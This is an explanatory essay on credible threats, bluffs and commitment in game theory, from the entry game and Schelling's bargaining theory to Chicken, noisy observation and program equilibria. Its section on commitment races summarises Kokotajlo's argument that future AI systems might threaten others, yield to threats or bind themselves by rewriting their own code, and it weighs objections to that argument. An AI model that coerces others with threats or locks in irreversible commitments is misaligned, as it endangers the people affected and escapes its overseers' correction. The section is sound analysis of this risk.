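# Credible commitment and bluffing among strategic agents

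## Games, credible threats and the terms used

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. The participants, called players, can be firms, governments, people at a card table or computer programs. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern established the discipline with a book in 1944. Threats and bluffs belong mostly to non-cooperative game theory, the branch in which players cannot make binding agreements. Players may talk, but each has to judge whether the others will do what they say.

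A threat or promise is credible when the other side has reason to expect the speaker to carry it out. The problem of credible commitment is how to give the other side that reason, even though the speaker would often rather not follow through when the time comes. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) made this problem central to the study of bargaining and nuclear deterrence. On Schelling's account, deterrence exploits force without using it, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. If the threat fails, both sides can end up with an outcome that neither wanted. Bluffing also relies on uncertainty about what a player will do or how strong it is.

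Some of the players that researchers now study are language-model agents. A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained on text, like those behind chatbots) that receives a role, a history of play and a set of actions, and chooses what to say and do. Ordinary code around the model writes the prompts, carries out the chosen actions and feeds back the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness.

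### The entry game

A small game shows what makes a threat empty. One firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself, and a second firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 4. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it, which gives each firm 1, or fight a price war, which gives each −1. These numbers are payoffs, which represent everything a player cares about, not only money. Before the entrant decides, the incumbent announces that it will fight any entry.

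A strategy in such a game is a complete plan that covers situations that may never arise, so the incumbent's strategy includes a response to entry even if no entry occurs. The table gives the entrant's payoff first.

| | Incumbent plans to accommodate | Incumbent plans to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant enters | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Entrant stays out | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. In one equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. Staying out would cut the entrant's payoff from 1 to 0, and fighting would cut the incumbent's from 1 to −1. In another, the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight if it enters. Entering would cut the entrant's payoff from 0 to −1, and the incumbent gains nothing by changing its plan because it gets 4 without entry either way. The second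 equilibrium is much better for the incumbent than the first.

The incumbent can deter entry without being certain to fight. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. If the incumbent would fight with probability q, the entrant's average payoff from entering is 1 − 2q, so any q of one half or more can keep the entrant out.

Backward induction, which solves a game from its last decision to its first, shows what is wrong with the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out. At the last decision the entrant is already in the market, and the incumbent accommodates because that gives it 1 rather than −1. The entrant foresees this and enters, since entering gives it 1 and staying out gives it 0. The announcement does not change these payoffs, so it should not change the entrant's decision. Bonanno (2015), in the open textbook *Game Theory*, uses the same example with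 payoffs in millions of dollars and calls the incumbent's plan an incredible threat, because the incumbent would not want to carry it out once the entrant was in the market.

Reinhard Selten turned this reasoning into a general requirement in 1965. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies are also best replies from every later point at which play could restart, including points the players never expect to reach. The equilibrium in which the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight does not meet this requirement, since fighting is not a best reply after entry, but the one in which the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates does. Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Nash and John Harsanyi. In the *Award ceremony speech*, Mäler explained that some Nash equilibria rest on threats or promises that the player would have no interest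 in keeping, and that Selten could make sharper predictions by discarding them.

Whether a threat is credible depends on the speaker's own payoffs at the moment of decision. Schelling rejected the idea that a threat is plausible when it would hurt the other side more than the speaker, and the entry game shows why. If the entrant lost 100 in the price war instead of 1, the incumbent would still get 1 from accommodating and −1 from fighting, so it would still accommodate and its threat would still be empty. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) has an entry game in which the incumbent earns 3 by fighting and only 2 by not fighting, so backward induction predicts a fight and the entrant should believe the threat.

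An incumbent that would gain more by accommodating entry than by fighting it can sometimes change its payoffs beforehand, for instance by giving up the option to accommodate. The calculation also becomes more complicated if other potential entrants are watching. Even for a single encounter, the argument assumes that the entrant knows the incumbent's payoffs, which may not be true.

### What the entrant does not know

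Real entrants seldom know that much. In papers of 1967 and 1968, Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which players lack information about one another's aims. According to Mäler, game theorists had until then thought this difficulty insurmountable. The usual method is to give each player a type, which is what it privately knows about itself, such as its strength or its willingness to fight. The other players do not see the type, but they hold beliefs about how likely each possible type is.

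Suppose that some incumbents are weak, with the payoffs in the table, while others are tough and earn 2 from a price war, so they prefer it to accommodating. Of every 100 incumbents, 20 are tough. The entrant expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 from entering, so it enters. Now suppose the entrant can see whether the incumbent has built an extra factory before it decides. All 20 tough incumbents build one, and so do 10 of the 80 weak ones. Since 20 of the 30 builders are tough, an entrant who sees a new factory should raise its estimate that the incumbent is tough from 1/5 to 2/3. It now expects 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3 from entering, so it stays out. Revising a belief in this way, based on how often each type would take the observed action, is called Bayesian updating.

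The figure of 10 weak builders was arbitrary, and it would not last. If a factory keeps entrants away, a weak incumbent that builds one earns 4 instead of 1, so it will build whenever the factory costs less than 3. If all 80 build, the entrant learns nothing from seeing a factory, its estimate of the chance that the incumbent is strong falls back to one in five, and entry resumes. Weak incumbents can remain split between building and not building only if the entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out. This happens when it puts the chance of facing a strong incumbent at one half, which requires 20 of the 80 weak incumbents to build.

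A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which each player does the best it can, given its beliefs, at every point where it has to move. The beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. It doesn't apply after a move that has zero probability under those strategies, and much of the technical literature is about what players should believe then. An equilibrium is separating if different types act differently, so that observers can tell them apart, and pooling if all types act alike, so that observers learn nothing about a player's type from its actions.

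### Threats, warnings, promises and assurances

People often use several of these terms interchangeably in everyday speech. Schelling used "threat" narrowly, for a declaration that you will do something harmful if the other player acts in a certain way, when you would plainly prefer not to do it once that happened. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat in this sense, but telling them that you will call the police is a *warning*, because you would want to call anyway and are only passing on true information about your incentives. So a weak incumbent that says "enter and I will fight" is making a threat, while a tough one that says the same words is giving a warning.

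Schiller's *Is that a threat?*, a philosophical study of threats as speech acts, distinguishes warnings from threats differently. Someone who shouts that a rope bridge will break under a second person is warning that person about the world. A threat tries to change the interaction between the two parties, and it can be credible because the threatened act really is the speaker's best response. Schelling would have called that case a warning, while granting that ordinary language calls it a threat. The broad usage is hard to avoid when the listener does not know the speaker's payoffs, since the listener then cannot tell whether the statement is a threat or a warning in Schelling's sense.

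Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, treats both threats and promises as conditional moves that serve either deterrence, which aims to stop the other side from acting, or compellence, which aims to make it act.

A *promise* is a declaration that one will do something the other side welcomes, usually in return for something. As with a threat, the other side may doubt that it will be carried out. In one of Bonanno's exercises, a kidnapper takes your pet tortoise and demands $1,000, threatening to kill it if you do not pay and promising to free it if you do. You would rather pay than lose the tortoise, but you would rather keep the money if the tortoise is going to die anyway. A professional kidnapper wants a reputation for carrying out both threats and promises, so you should pay. A one-time kidnapper prefers to kill the hostage whatever you do, to destroy evidence. This makes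 the threat believable but not the promise, so you should not pay.

Hence the need for an *assurance*: a statement, often left implicit, that the harm will not follow if the other side complies. Schelling noted that the threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if it comes with an implied promise of restraint, and that an enemy who fears a surprise attack regardless may decide to strike first. Another of Schelling's examples puts numbers on this. A player who can only threaten ends up with 2. The opponent would get 1 by defying the threat and 0 by giving in, because the threatener would then take advantage of the surrender, so the threat is useless and the player does not bother to make it. If the player can also promise restraint, giving in is worth 4 to the opponent, who gives in, and the player gets 4 as well. (Writers on strategy also use "assurance" for any welcome statement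 that the speaker would act on anyway, the friendly counterpart of a warning.)

A *commitment* is a step that removes one's own later options or makes them less attractive, so that the stated course becomes the best one left. In another of Schelling's examples, a smoker who wants to quit makes a commitment by taking a holiday deep in the wilds without cigarettes. Merely announcing the plan to quit would not be a commitment. Schelling described a threat as a commitment to a *reaction*, because it fixes how one will respond to the other player's action, whereas an ordinary commitment fixes what one will do. This description holds only if an actual commitment backs the threat, and the incumbent in the entry game has none.

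A *signal* is any action or statement, such as building the extra factory, from which others draw conclusions about a player's type or intention. Signals can separate types when sending them lowers some types' payoffs more than others'. *Cheap talk* consists of statements that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind no one and cannot be checked.

### Bluffs and lies

To *bluff* is to act or speak as a stronger or more determined type would, in order to pass for one. The weak incumbents who built factories were bluffing, and so is a poker player who raises with a poor hand. Both are bluffs about strength, because the balance sheet or the cards already exist when the player bluffs, and an opponent who could see them could check.

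A threat that the speaker would not carry out is a bluff about intention, and it cannot be checked by turning over a hidden card, as a poker bluff can. In Schiller's example, a group of friends is choosing a film, and one of them threatens to go home if the others buy tickets for the film they prefer. Nobody wants that outcome, including the speaker, but the others can only test the threat by buying the tickets. When an opponent calls a poker player's bluff, the player loses the stake and the hand ends, but the friend must still decide whether to go home out of pride or sit through the film.

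Game theory narrows the gap between the two by explaining intentions in terms of payoffs. According to Schelling, someone bluffing about a threat can persuade the other side that carrying it out would do the threatener little harm, pretend to believe this mistakenly, or feign a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage. Each is a false claim about what kind of player the threatener is, so game theorists can model it as a bluff about type. However, some facts about type are much harder to inspect than a hand of cards, and a speaker may not know in advance how angry they will be.

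*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition of a *lie* as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person with the intention that this person believe it to be true. Some bluffs are therefore not lies. A player who raises on a poor hand states nothing about the cards, and someone who double bluffs tells the truth and expects the listener to disbelieve it. Many lies are also not bluffs, because they have nothing to do with seeming strong. An empty threat can be both, as when an incumbent says it will fight, fully expects to accommodate and wants the entrant to believe otherwise. The definition also requires the speaker to take the addressee to be a person, so under this definition nobody can lie to what they regard as a robot, though they can bluff it.

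Whether bluffing is wrong is a separate question. *The Moral Poker Face* argues that being allowed to bluff at cards does not make bluffing acceptable in everyday life, because card players know that bluffing is part of the game and people in ordinary dealings often do not.

### The ultimatum game

Under backward induction, the incumbent's threat was not credible because nobody would take −1 when 1 was on offer. Yet people in laboratory experiments often choose a lower payoff over a higher one in much the same way. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. The other accepts or refuses, and if they refuse, both get nothing. If players care only about money, the responder should take any positive amount, and the proposer should offer as little as possible. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games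 with perfect information* (2022) derives two subgame-perfect equilibria for a sum of 100. In one, the proposer keeps all 100 and the responder accepts every offer. In the other, the proposer keeps 99 and the responder refuses only an offer of nothing.

A responder who vows to refuse anything under 30 is thus in the same position as the weak incumbent, and proposers should not believe the threat. Yet responders reject offers of around 10 to 20% of the total more than half the time, according to *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game*. They do so without having made a threat, and usually with no later round in which they could benefit from refusing. Proposers seem to expect this. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* reports that most of them offer an equal split, which is in their own interest given how often low offers are rejected.

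The standard reply is that the calculation used the wrong payoffs. Bonanno argues that a list of monetary outcomes is not yet a game, because it leaves out how the players rank them. In one example, a junior business partner can accept 30% of the firm's assets, worth $30,000, or go to court and end up with $20,000 after legal fees. A partner who feels that only an equal split is fair may go to court anyway, giving up $10,000 to teach the senior partner a lesson. Backward induction still works with those preferences, and predicts that the senior partner will foresee this and offer half. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) makes the same point about the ultimatum game, where refusal is rational for someone who values fairness or self-respect as well as money, though not for someone who values only the money.

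Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave the idea a formula in 1999, which *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies to this game. A responder who receives x while the proposer keeps a larger amount y has the payoff

U = x − α(y − x),

where α measures how much the responder minds being behind. Take an offer of 2 out of 10. Accepting is worth 2 − 6α, and refusing is worth 0, since both players then have nothing. The responder refuses if α is greater than one third. More generally, the lowest acceptable share is α / (1 + 2α), which rises with α but never reaches one half, so even a very resentful responder accepts an equal split. For a responder with a high enough α, the threat to refuse a low offer is credible in exactly Selten's sense.

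The reply would be worthless if one could invent a new payoff after every surprising choice. The formula limits this because it makes further predictions, though some look doubtful. For example, it implies that the acceptable share does not depend on the size of the sum, so a person who refuses 2 out of 10 should also refuse 200,000 out of a million.

A rival explanation is that an unfair offer makes responders angry, and the anger overrides their interests, including any interest in fairness. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* supports the explanation based on preferences, but it also describes how evolution may have favoured a temper as a commitment device, since people treat someone fairly if they expect an outburst otherwise. Under either explanation, the proposer has to estimate how the responder will react to a low offer, and that reaction becomes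 part of the responder's type.

Refusal also seems to depend on who is making the offer. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* notes that responders refuse unfair offers much less often when they believe they are playing against a computer. This fits a wish to punish a person better than a dislike of unequal amounts. It could also fit a dislike of having less than someone else, since a computer has no use for its share.

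## Gaining by giving up options

The weak incumbent in the entry game could not deter anyone, because it would still be free to accommodate once the entrant was in the market. Suppose it first signs an enforceable contract to pay an outsider 3 if it ever accommodates. Accommodating is then worth 1 − 3 = −2 and a price war is worth −1, so the incumbent would fight. The entrant foresees this and stays out, so the incumbent never pays the outsider. Making one of its own options worse has raised the incumbent's payoff from 1 to 4. Any penalty greater than 2 would have the same effect.

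*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), which later became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, built a theory of negotiation around this kind of move. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, which he had not read. Five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations then gave him examples.

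In the essay, Schelling asked why anyone ever concedes. If a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and the seller would part with it for much less, many prices suit both of them better than no sale. But whatever price they name, at least one of them would have accepted a worse one, and the other knows it. Schelling concluded that expectations settle the price, because someone concedes once they are convinced that the other will not. A buyer who visibly cannot concede therefore has an advantage over one who would just prefer not to.

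### How players bind themselves

Suppose the buyer wants to pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then leave the buyer $2,000 worse off than not buying, so the buyer would sincerely refuse, and the seller could only take $16,000 or keep the house.

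Schelling also saw that the seller could get around the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party earns nothing from a sale at $16,000, so it gains by accepting. The incumbent's contract has the same weakness. Such contracts work best when the third party is hard to reach, or runs a business that depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

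A player can also give up options by bargaining through a delegate. If a board has authorised its agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for months, the agent cannot pay more, even if the board badly wants the house. Union leaders sometimes stir up their members before wage talks to the point where the leaders would lose their posts if they settled for less. National leaders can do something similar with public statements, if voters would punish them for conceding. Newer ways to give up options include machines that bargain for their owners and programs whose code others can read.

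An army that burns the bridges behind it can no longer retreat. Schelling gave the related example of posting a token force of troops where it cannot escape, which makes full resistance more likely. Once one side can no longer avoid a disaster, only the other side can. Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns which party had the last opportunity to prevent an accident.

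Cutting communication can protect a player against someone else's commitment. A kidnapper cannot collect a ransom without a way to reach the victim's relatives. But the player has to become unreachable before the other side makes the commitment, not just before the message about it arrives.

Commitments also hold better when they rest on a principle. A union that insists on exactly $2.07½ an hour can be asked why it won't accept $2.02¼. If the figure comes from a rule that wages should rise with the cost of living, the union has a reason to refuse less.

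Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to make commitments like these. Most methods were ambiguous or only occasionally available. The value of a commitment therefore depends on whether the other player sees it, whether it can be undone, and whether the other player is trying to make one too.

### What moving first is worth

Game theorists call the player who commits first the leader and the player who replies the follower. The model goes back to the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a firm that fixes its output before its rival does. The leader works out the follower's best reply to each strategy the leader could choose, then commits to the strategy with the highest payoff for itself given those replies. The value of moving first is the difference between this payoff and what the leader would get if both players chose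 at the same time.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, showed that leadership is an advantage in two-player games if the leader can commit to any mixed strategy. The core of the reasoning is short. The leader can always commit to the strategy it would have used in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and the follower's old reply is then still a best reply.

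Ties cause the only difficulty, because a follower with several equally good replies may choose one that hurts the leader. The leader can usually break the tie by slightly changing its probabilities. In the entry game, the entrant is indifferent when the chance of a fight is 0.5, so committing to a chance of 0.51 keeps it out. Some games have ties that no such change can break. For these, von Stengel and Zamir show that the whole set of payoffs the leader might get is at least as high as the set from simultaneous play. This holds for both Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria, in which players act on a shared random signal such as a traffic light.

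All this assumes that the leader can commit to whatever it likes. In Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier's *The Limits of Commitment*, the leader can only commit to staying within certain sets of actions. If those sets divide its actions into neighbouring intervals, its payoff lies between the simultaneous payoff and the Stackelberg payoff. With other sets, limited commitment can leave the leader with less than its lowest payoff from simultaneous play, where it can't commit at all.

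### When both players try to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table lists your payoff first.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Whether you expect the other driver to swerve or go straight, your best response is to do the opposite. So there are two Nash equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If the other driver swerves with probability p, your expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) from swerving and 4p from going straight. These are equal when p is one half. If both drivers swerve with probability one half, each gets 2 on average, and they crash one time in four.

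If you throw your steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver, that driver can swerve for 1 or crash for 0, and so swerves. You get 4, twice your expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium. van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, studied games in which players can choose whether to move early or late. Moving early forces the opponent to adapt but gives up the chance to adapt to the opponent. Most mixed equilibria do not survive once players have this choice. The one in Chicken fails because a driver who expects 2 from waiting can get 4 by moving first.

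The other driver can also try to commit to going straight. Suppose each driver's attempt succeeds with probability one half, and neither knows in time what the other is doing. If only one attempt succeeds, the committed driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both succeed, they crash and get 0 each. If neither succeeds, they play the mixed equilibrium and get 2 each. When both drivers try, each therefore gets (0 + 4 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.75 on average. The payoffs for the other combinations are calculated in the same way.

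| | Other driver tries to commit | Other driver does not try |
|---|---|---|
| You try to commit | 1.75, 1.75 | 3, 1.5 |
| You do not try | 1.5, 3 | 2, 2 |

Trying is a dominant strategy: it gives a driver a higher payoff whatever the other driver does (3 instead of 2, or 1.75 instead of 1.5). So both drivers try, and both do worse than if neither had been able to. They also crash more often, in 5 cases out of 16 instead of 4.

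The result depends on how reliable the attempts to commit are. If each succeeds with probability q, a driver whose opponent tries to commit has an expected payoff of 2 + q − 3q² from trying too and 2 − q from holding back. Trying is better as long as q is below two thirds. When q is between one third and two thirds, both drivers try and each has an expected payoff below 2. When q is below one third, the attempts help them, because a single successful commitment gives the two drivers 5 in total, compared with 4 in the mixed equilibrium. When q is above two thirds, trying is better only if the other driver holds back, so the drivers face a second game of Chicken over which of them gets to commit.

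### When the follower may not see the commitment

In a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel gains a driver nothing if the other driver can't see it. Bagwell (1995) went further in *Commitment and observability in games*, arguing that even slight random error, or noise, in what the follower observes eliminates the advantage of moving first.

One firm, the leader, can build a large or a small plant, and a rival can then hold back or expand. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

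| | Rival holds back | Rival expands |
|---|---|---|
| Leader builds a large plant | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader builds a small plant | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

A small plant earns the leader more than a large one whatever the rival does. If the firms choose at the same time, the leader therefore builds a small plant, the rival expands, and both get 4. If the rival sees the plant before choosing, the leader builds a large one, the rival holds back, and the leader gets 5.

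Suppose instead that the rival receives a report on the plant's size that is right 99% of the time. The leader can then no longer build a large plant with certainty in equilibrium. If it did, the rival would already know the size, put any report of a small plant down to error, and hold back regardless of the report. But then the leader could build a small plant and collect 6. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises pays 4 each, the same as if the rival could see nothing.

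van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. The example has an equilibrium in which the leader builds a large plant 99% of the time. The rival holds back after a report of a large plant. After a report of a small one, it is equally likely that the report is wrong and that the leader really did build small, so the rival is indifferent, and it holds back about 49% of the time. These odds leave the leader indifferent between the two plants, and it expects about 4.99, almost the full 5. van Damme and Hurkens proved that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

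That leaves the question of which equilibrium players would reach. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, analysed a wide range of learning and evolutionary processes and found that almost all of them allow the outcome in which the first mover has no advantage. However, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a similar game, each with a different quality of signal, in which the choices of experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction. Few real players are as certain as his argument requires, since it assumes a rival so sure of the leader's choice that a 99% accurate report cannot change its mind.

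A small cost of observing the leader's action can remove the value of commitment, just as noise can. A follower that is certain what the leader will do has no reason to pay to check, and if it doesn't check, the leader can act differently without changing the follower's response. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small observation cost leaves players with the payoffs they would get if the leader's action were unobservable. Allowing for players who make mistakes restores the value of commitment. Commitment can also keep its value among fully rational players. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the follower choose how precise a signal to buy and finds a mixed-strategy equilibrium that fully preserves the leader's advantage.

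### When a player can back out

If a threat fails to deter, both sides usually want to escape the commitment behind it. Schelling therefore advised leaving as little room for judgement as possible. A threat to punish "serious" violations lets both sides escape by agreeing afterwards that the violation was not serious, and the threatened player can foresee this. An opponent can also attack a commitment by argument. If a union demands that pay follow "productivity", for instance, the employer can show that the word has several meanings and that a lower offer satisfies one of them.

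In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model of this problem, two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each bargainer privately learns how much they would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. If both stand firm, there is no deal. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford found that when large losses from backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. Even weak commitments can lead to disagreement because a bargainer who can probably back down without much loss risks little by making a bold demand, and the other side may back down instead.

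Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a harsher result in 2008 by giving each attempt at commitment a small cost and eliminating, step by step, every strategy that a rational bargainer would never use. If attempts never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them one bargainer takes everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. If each attempt succeeds with a probability q below 1, only one outcome remains. It ends in conflict when both attempts succeed, which has probability q², or 25% when q is 0.5 and 81% when q is 0.9. More reliable commitments therefore make conflict more likely, until they become perfectly reliable and one bargainer may give way in advance.

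Deadlock need not last forever if commitments can lapse. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments lapse at random times and bargainers can make new ones. This leads to a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other's commitment will lapse first. Miettinen and Perea find that short-lived commitments avoid this kind of wasteful delay.

When more than two parties negotiate, the effect of commitment depends on the voting rule. In the model of *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, each party can declare that it will reject any share below some threshold, and the declaration binds it with a given probability. If agreement must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful conflict, but under any majority rule every equilibrium is efficient. A party gains little from making such a commitment under majority rule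 because the others can form a majority without it.

### Anger and guilt

The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can act as commitments. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that guilt can stop someone from cheating even when they would benefit from it, and anger can drive someone to punish a cheat even when doing so brings them more harm than benefit. Guilt therefore makes a person's promises more credible, and anger does the same for their threats. Someone prone to both emotions may lose out on a particular occasion but still do better over a lifetime, because others offer them more deals and insult them less.

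This works only if others can recognise the disposition. A person who looks honest but feels no guilt would get the deals and keep the option of cheating. *Emotions as strategic signals* makes a deeper criticism of Frank's theory, arguing that it relies on a version of the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization". This is the idea that a rational person can adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, and then act on it even when cheating would pay more. Critics of Gauthier object that a rational player cheats if cheating really would pay more, and that if the player's feelings make cheating unattractive, the stated payoffs were wrong. The second half of that objection is compatible with much of Frank's proposal. A temper can still make a threat credible, as a dislike of unfairness does in the ultimatum game, even if nobody chose it as a strategy.

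### Commitment races

The two drivers did worse because each tried to commit without knowing what the other was doing. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that future AI systems with general abilities could face the same pressure on a much larger scale, since they might commit by changing their own code.

The argument is about agents Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, which choose solely by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about, even if someone created it maliciously. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats itself, unless it cares enough about its reputation. An agent that commits early can therefore control the behaviour of those that commit later.

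Whether an agent commits "early" depends mostly on what it knows, not on clock time. An agent is late if it already knows of another agent's commitment when it chooses, because it will then adapt to that commitment. Studying other agents is therefore risky, and each agent has a reason to commit while it still knows little. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make incompatible commitments.

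Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but differ on what counts as bullying. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose that B can have 60 as long as A takes no more than 30, and that B loses two for every further unit A takes, so that A can also get at most 60. The Nash solution gives A 30 and B 60, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 40 each. If A has committed to punish anyone who leaves it less than 40, and B to punish anyone who leaves it less than 60, they will fight, although each is asking only for what it considers fair.

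One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this problem and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would weigh the benefits of thinking longer, but that each gains individually by committing sooner, even though all would gain if everyone waited. The drivers' dominant strategy had the same structure. A second objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people cannot bind themselves for life at will, whereas an AI system might, and that some AI systems could be harder to retaliate against or less concerned about reputation. A third objection is that an agent so easily rushed would also fall for other foolish arguments, and so be harmless. Kokotajlo says only that we should hope so but not count on it.

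Other critics deny that a rational agent would give in to whoever committed first. In the example, A could respond to B's demand for 60 by agreeing with a probability just below two thirds. B would then expect slightly less than the 40 that A thinks fair, and would gain nothing by insisting on more. The two would lose about a third of their deals, which is much better than a war. This policy removes the incentive to make greedy commitments if the other side expects it and responds to incentives. It does not help against an agent that has already committed, or one that hopes to make A adapt by being even more stubborn.

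The philosopher Derek Parfit described that danger in 1984. In his example, one of two people on a desert island has a bomb, always carries out threats, and uses them to enslave the other. The victim escapes by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. One day the bomb's owner forgets this and demands a coconut, threatening to blow them both up, and both die when the victim refuses.

Agents might also be able to avoid the hurry to commit. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent could resist others' influence by not simulating them until it had settled its own commitment, and so could take its time. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still had the more modest hope that the proposed scheme could keep a small clash between two commitments from growing into a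 disaster. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

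## Commitment by programs that others can read

A player can also commit by handing the decision to a program and showing the other player its code. Suppose the incumbent in the entry game published a program that starts a price war whenever a rival enters, and could not replace it afterwards. A rival could read the code and see that the threat was real. This is much like burning a bridge, but a program can also make its response depend on the other player's code, so a player can commit to cooperating only with those who have made a matching commitment.

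Game theorists study commitment by readable programs in program games. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's code before picking an action for its player. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium of such a game. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the best-known example to work by McAfee and Howard in the 1980s.

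### Identical programs

The example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists your payoff first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who meet once and choose directly therefore both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

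Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. The codes match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If you submit anything else, the other program defects. You then get 0 if your program cooperates or 1 if it defects, both worse than 3. The other player is in the same position, so neither gains by deviating.

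Open code does not guarantee cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since nothing you submit can change the behavior of a program that ignores your code.

The same method can support many other outcomes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state Tennenholtz's general result, a type of folk theorem. A program equilibrium can produce any set of payoffs that the players could reach through some choice of actions, possibly random, as long as each player gets at least the amount that the others cannot push it below. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that amount is 1, because a player who defects never gets less.

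The equilibria can therefore be lopsided. Suppose A's program tosses a fair coin to decide whether to cooperate and B's program always cooperates, but each program behaves this way only if the other's code is exactly as agreed. A gets 4 on average and B gets 1.5. Any other program would bring B at most 1, so B has no reason to switch.

In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar theorem for conditional commitments in general, including those that aren't computer programs. In any two-player game, suitable commitment devices can support every achievable pair of payoffs that gives both players at least their minimum. This includes payoffs that the players can reach only by coordinating their random choices. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can decline to commit and play the original game.

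Neither theorem specifies which outcome the players should choose. A prefers the lopsided pair of programs to the equal one, and if each player submits the program for its own favourite outcome, the programs do not match and both players defect. The players still have to bargain, but over programs instead of actions, and this could lead to a commitment race.

A more practical weakness of exact matching is that it fails over differences that don't affect what a program does. In *49*, a podcast interview by Filan (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that one extra space is enough to break it. So is writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" where the other programmer wrote "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an added comment. Players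 who can talk beforehand can agree on an exact text, but this is hard for organisations that write large programs independently and at different times.

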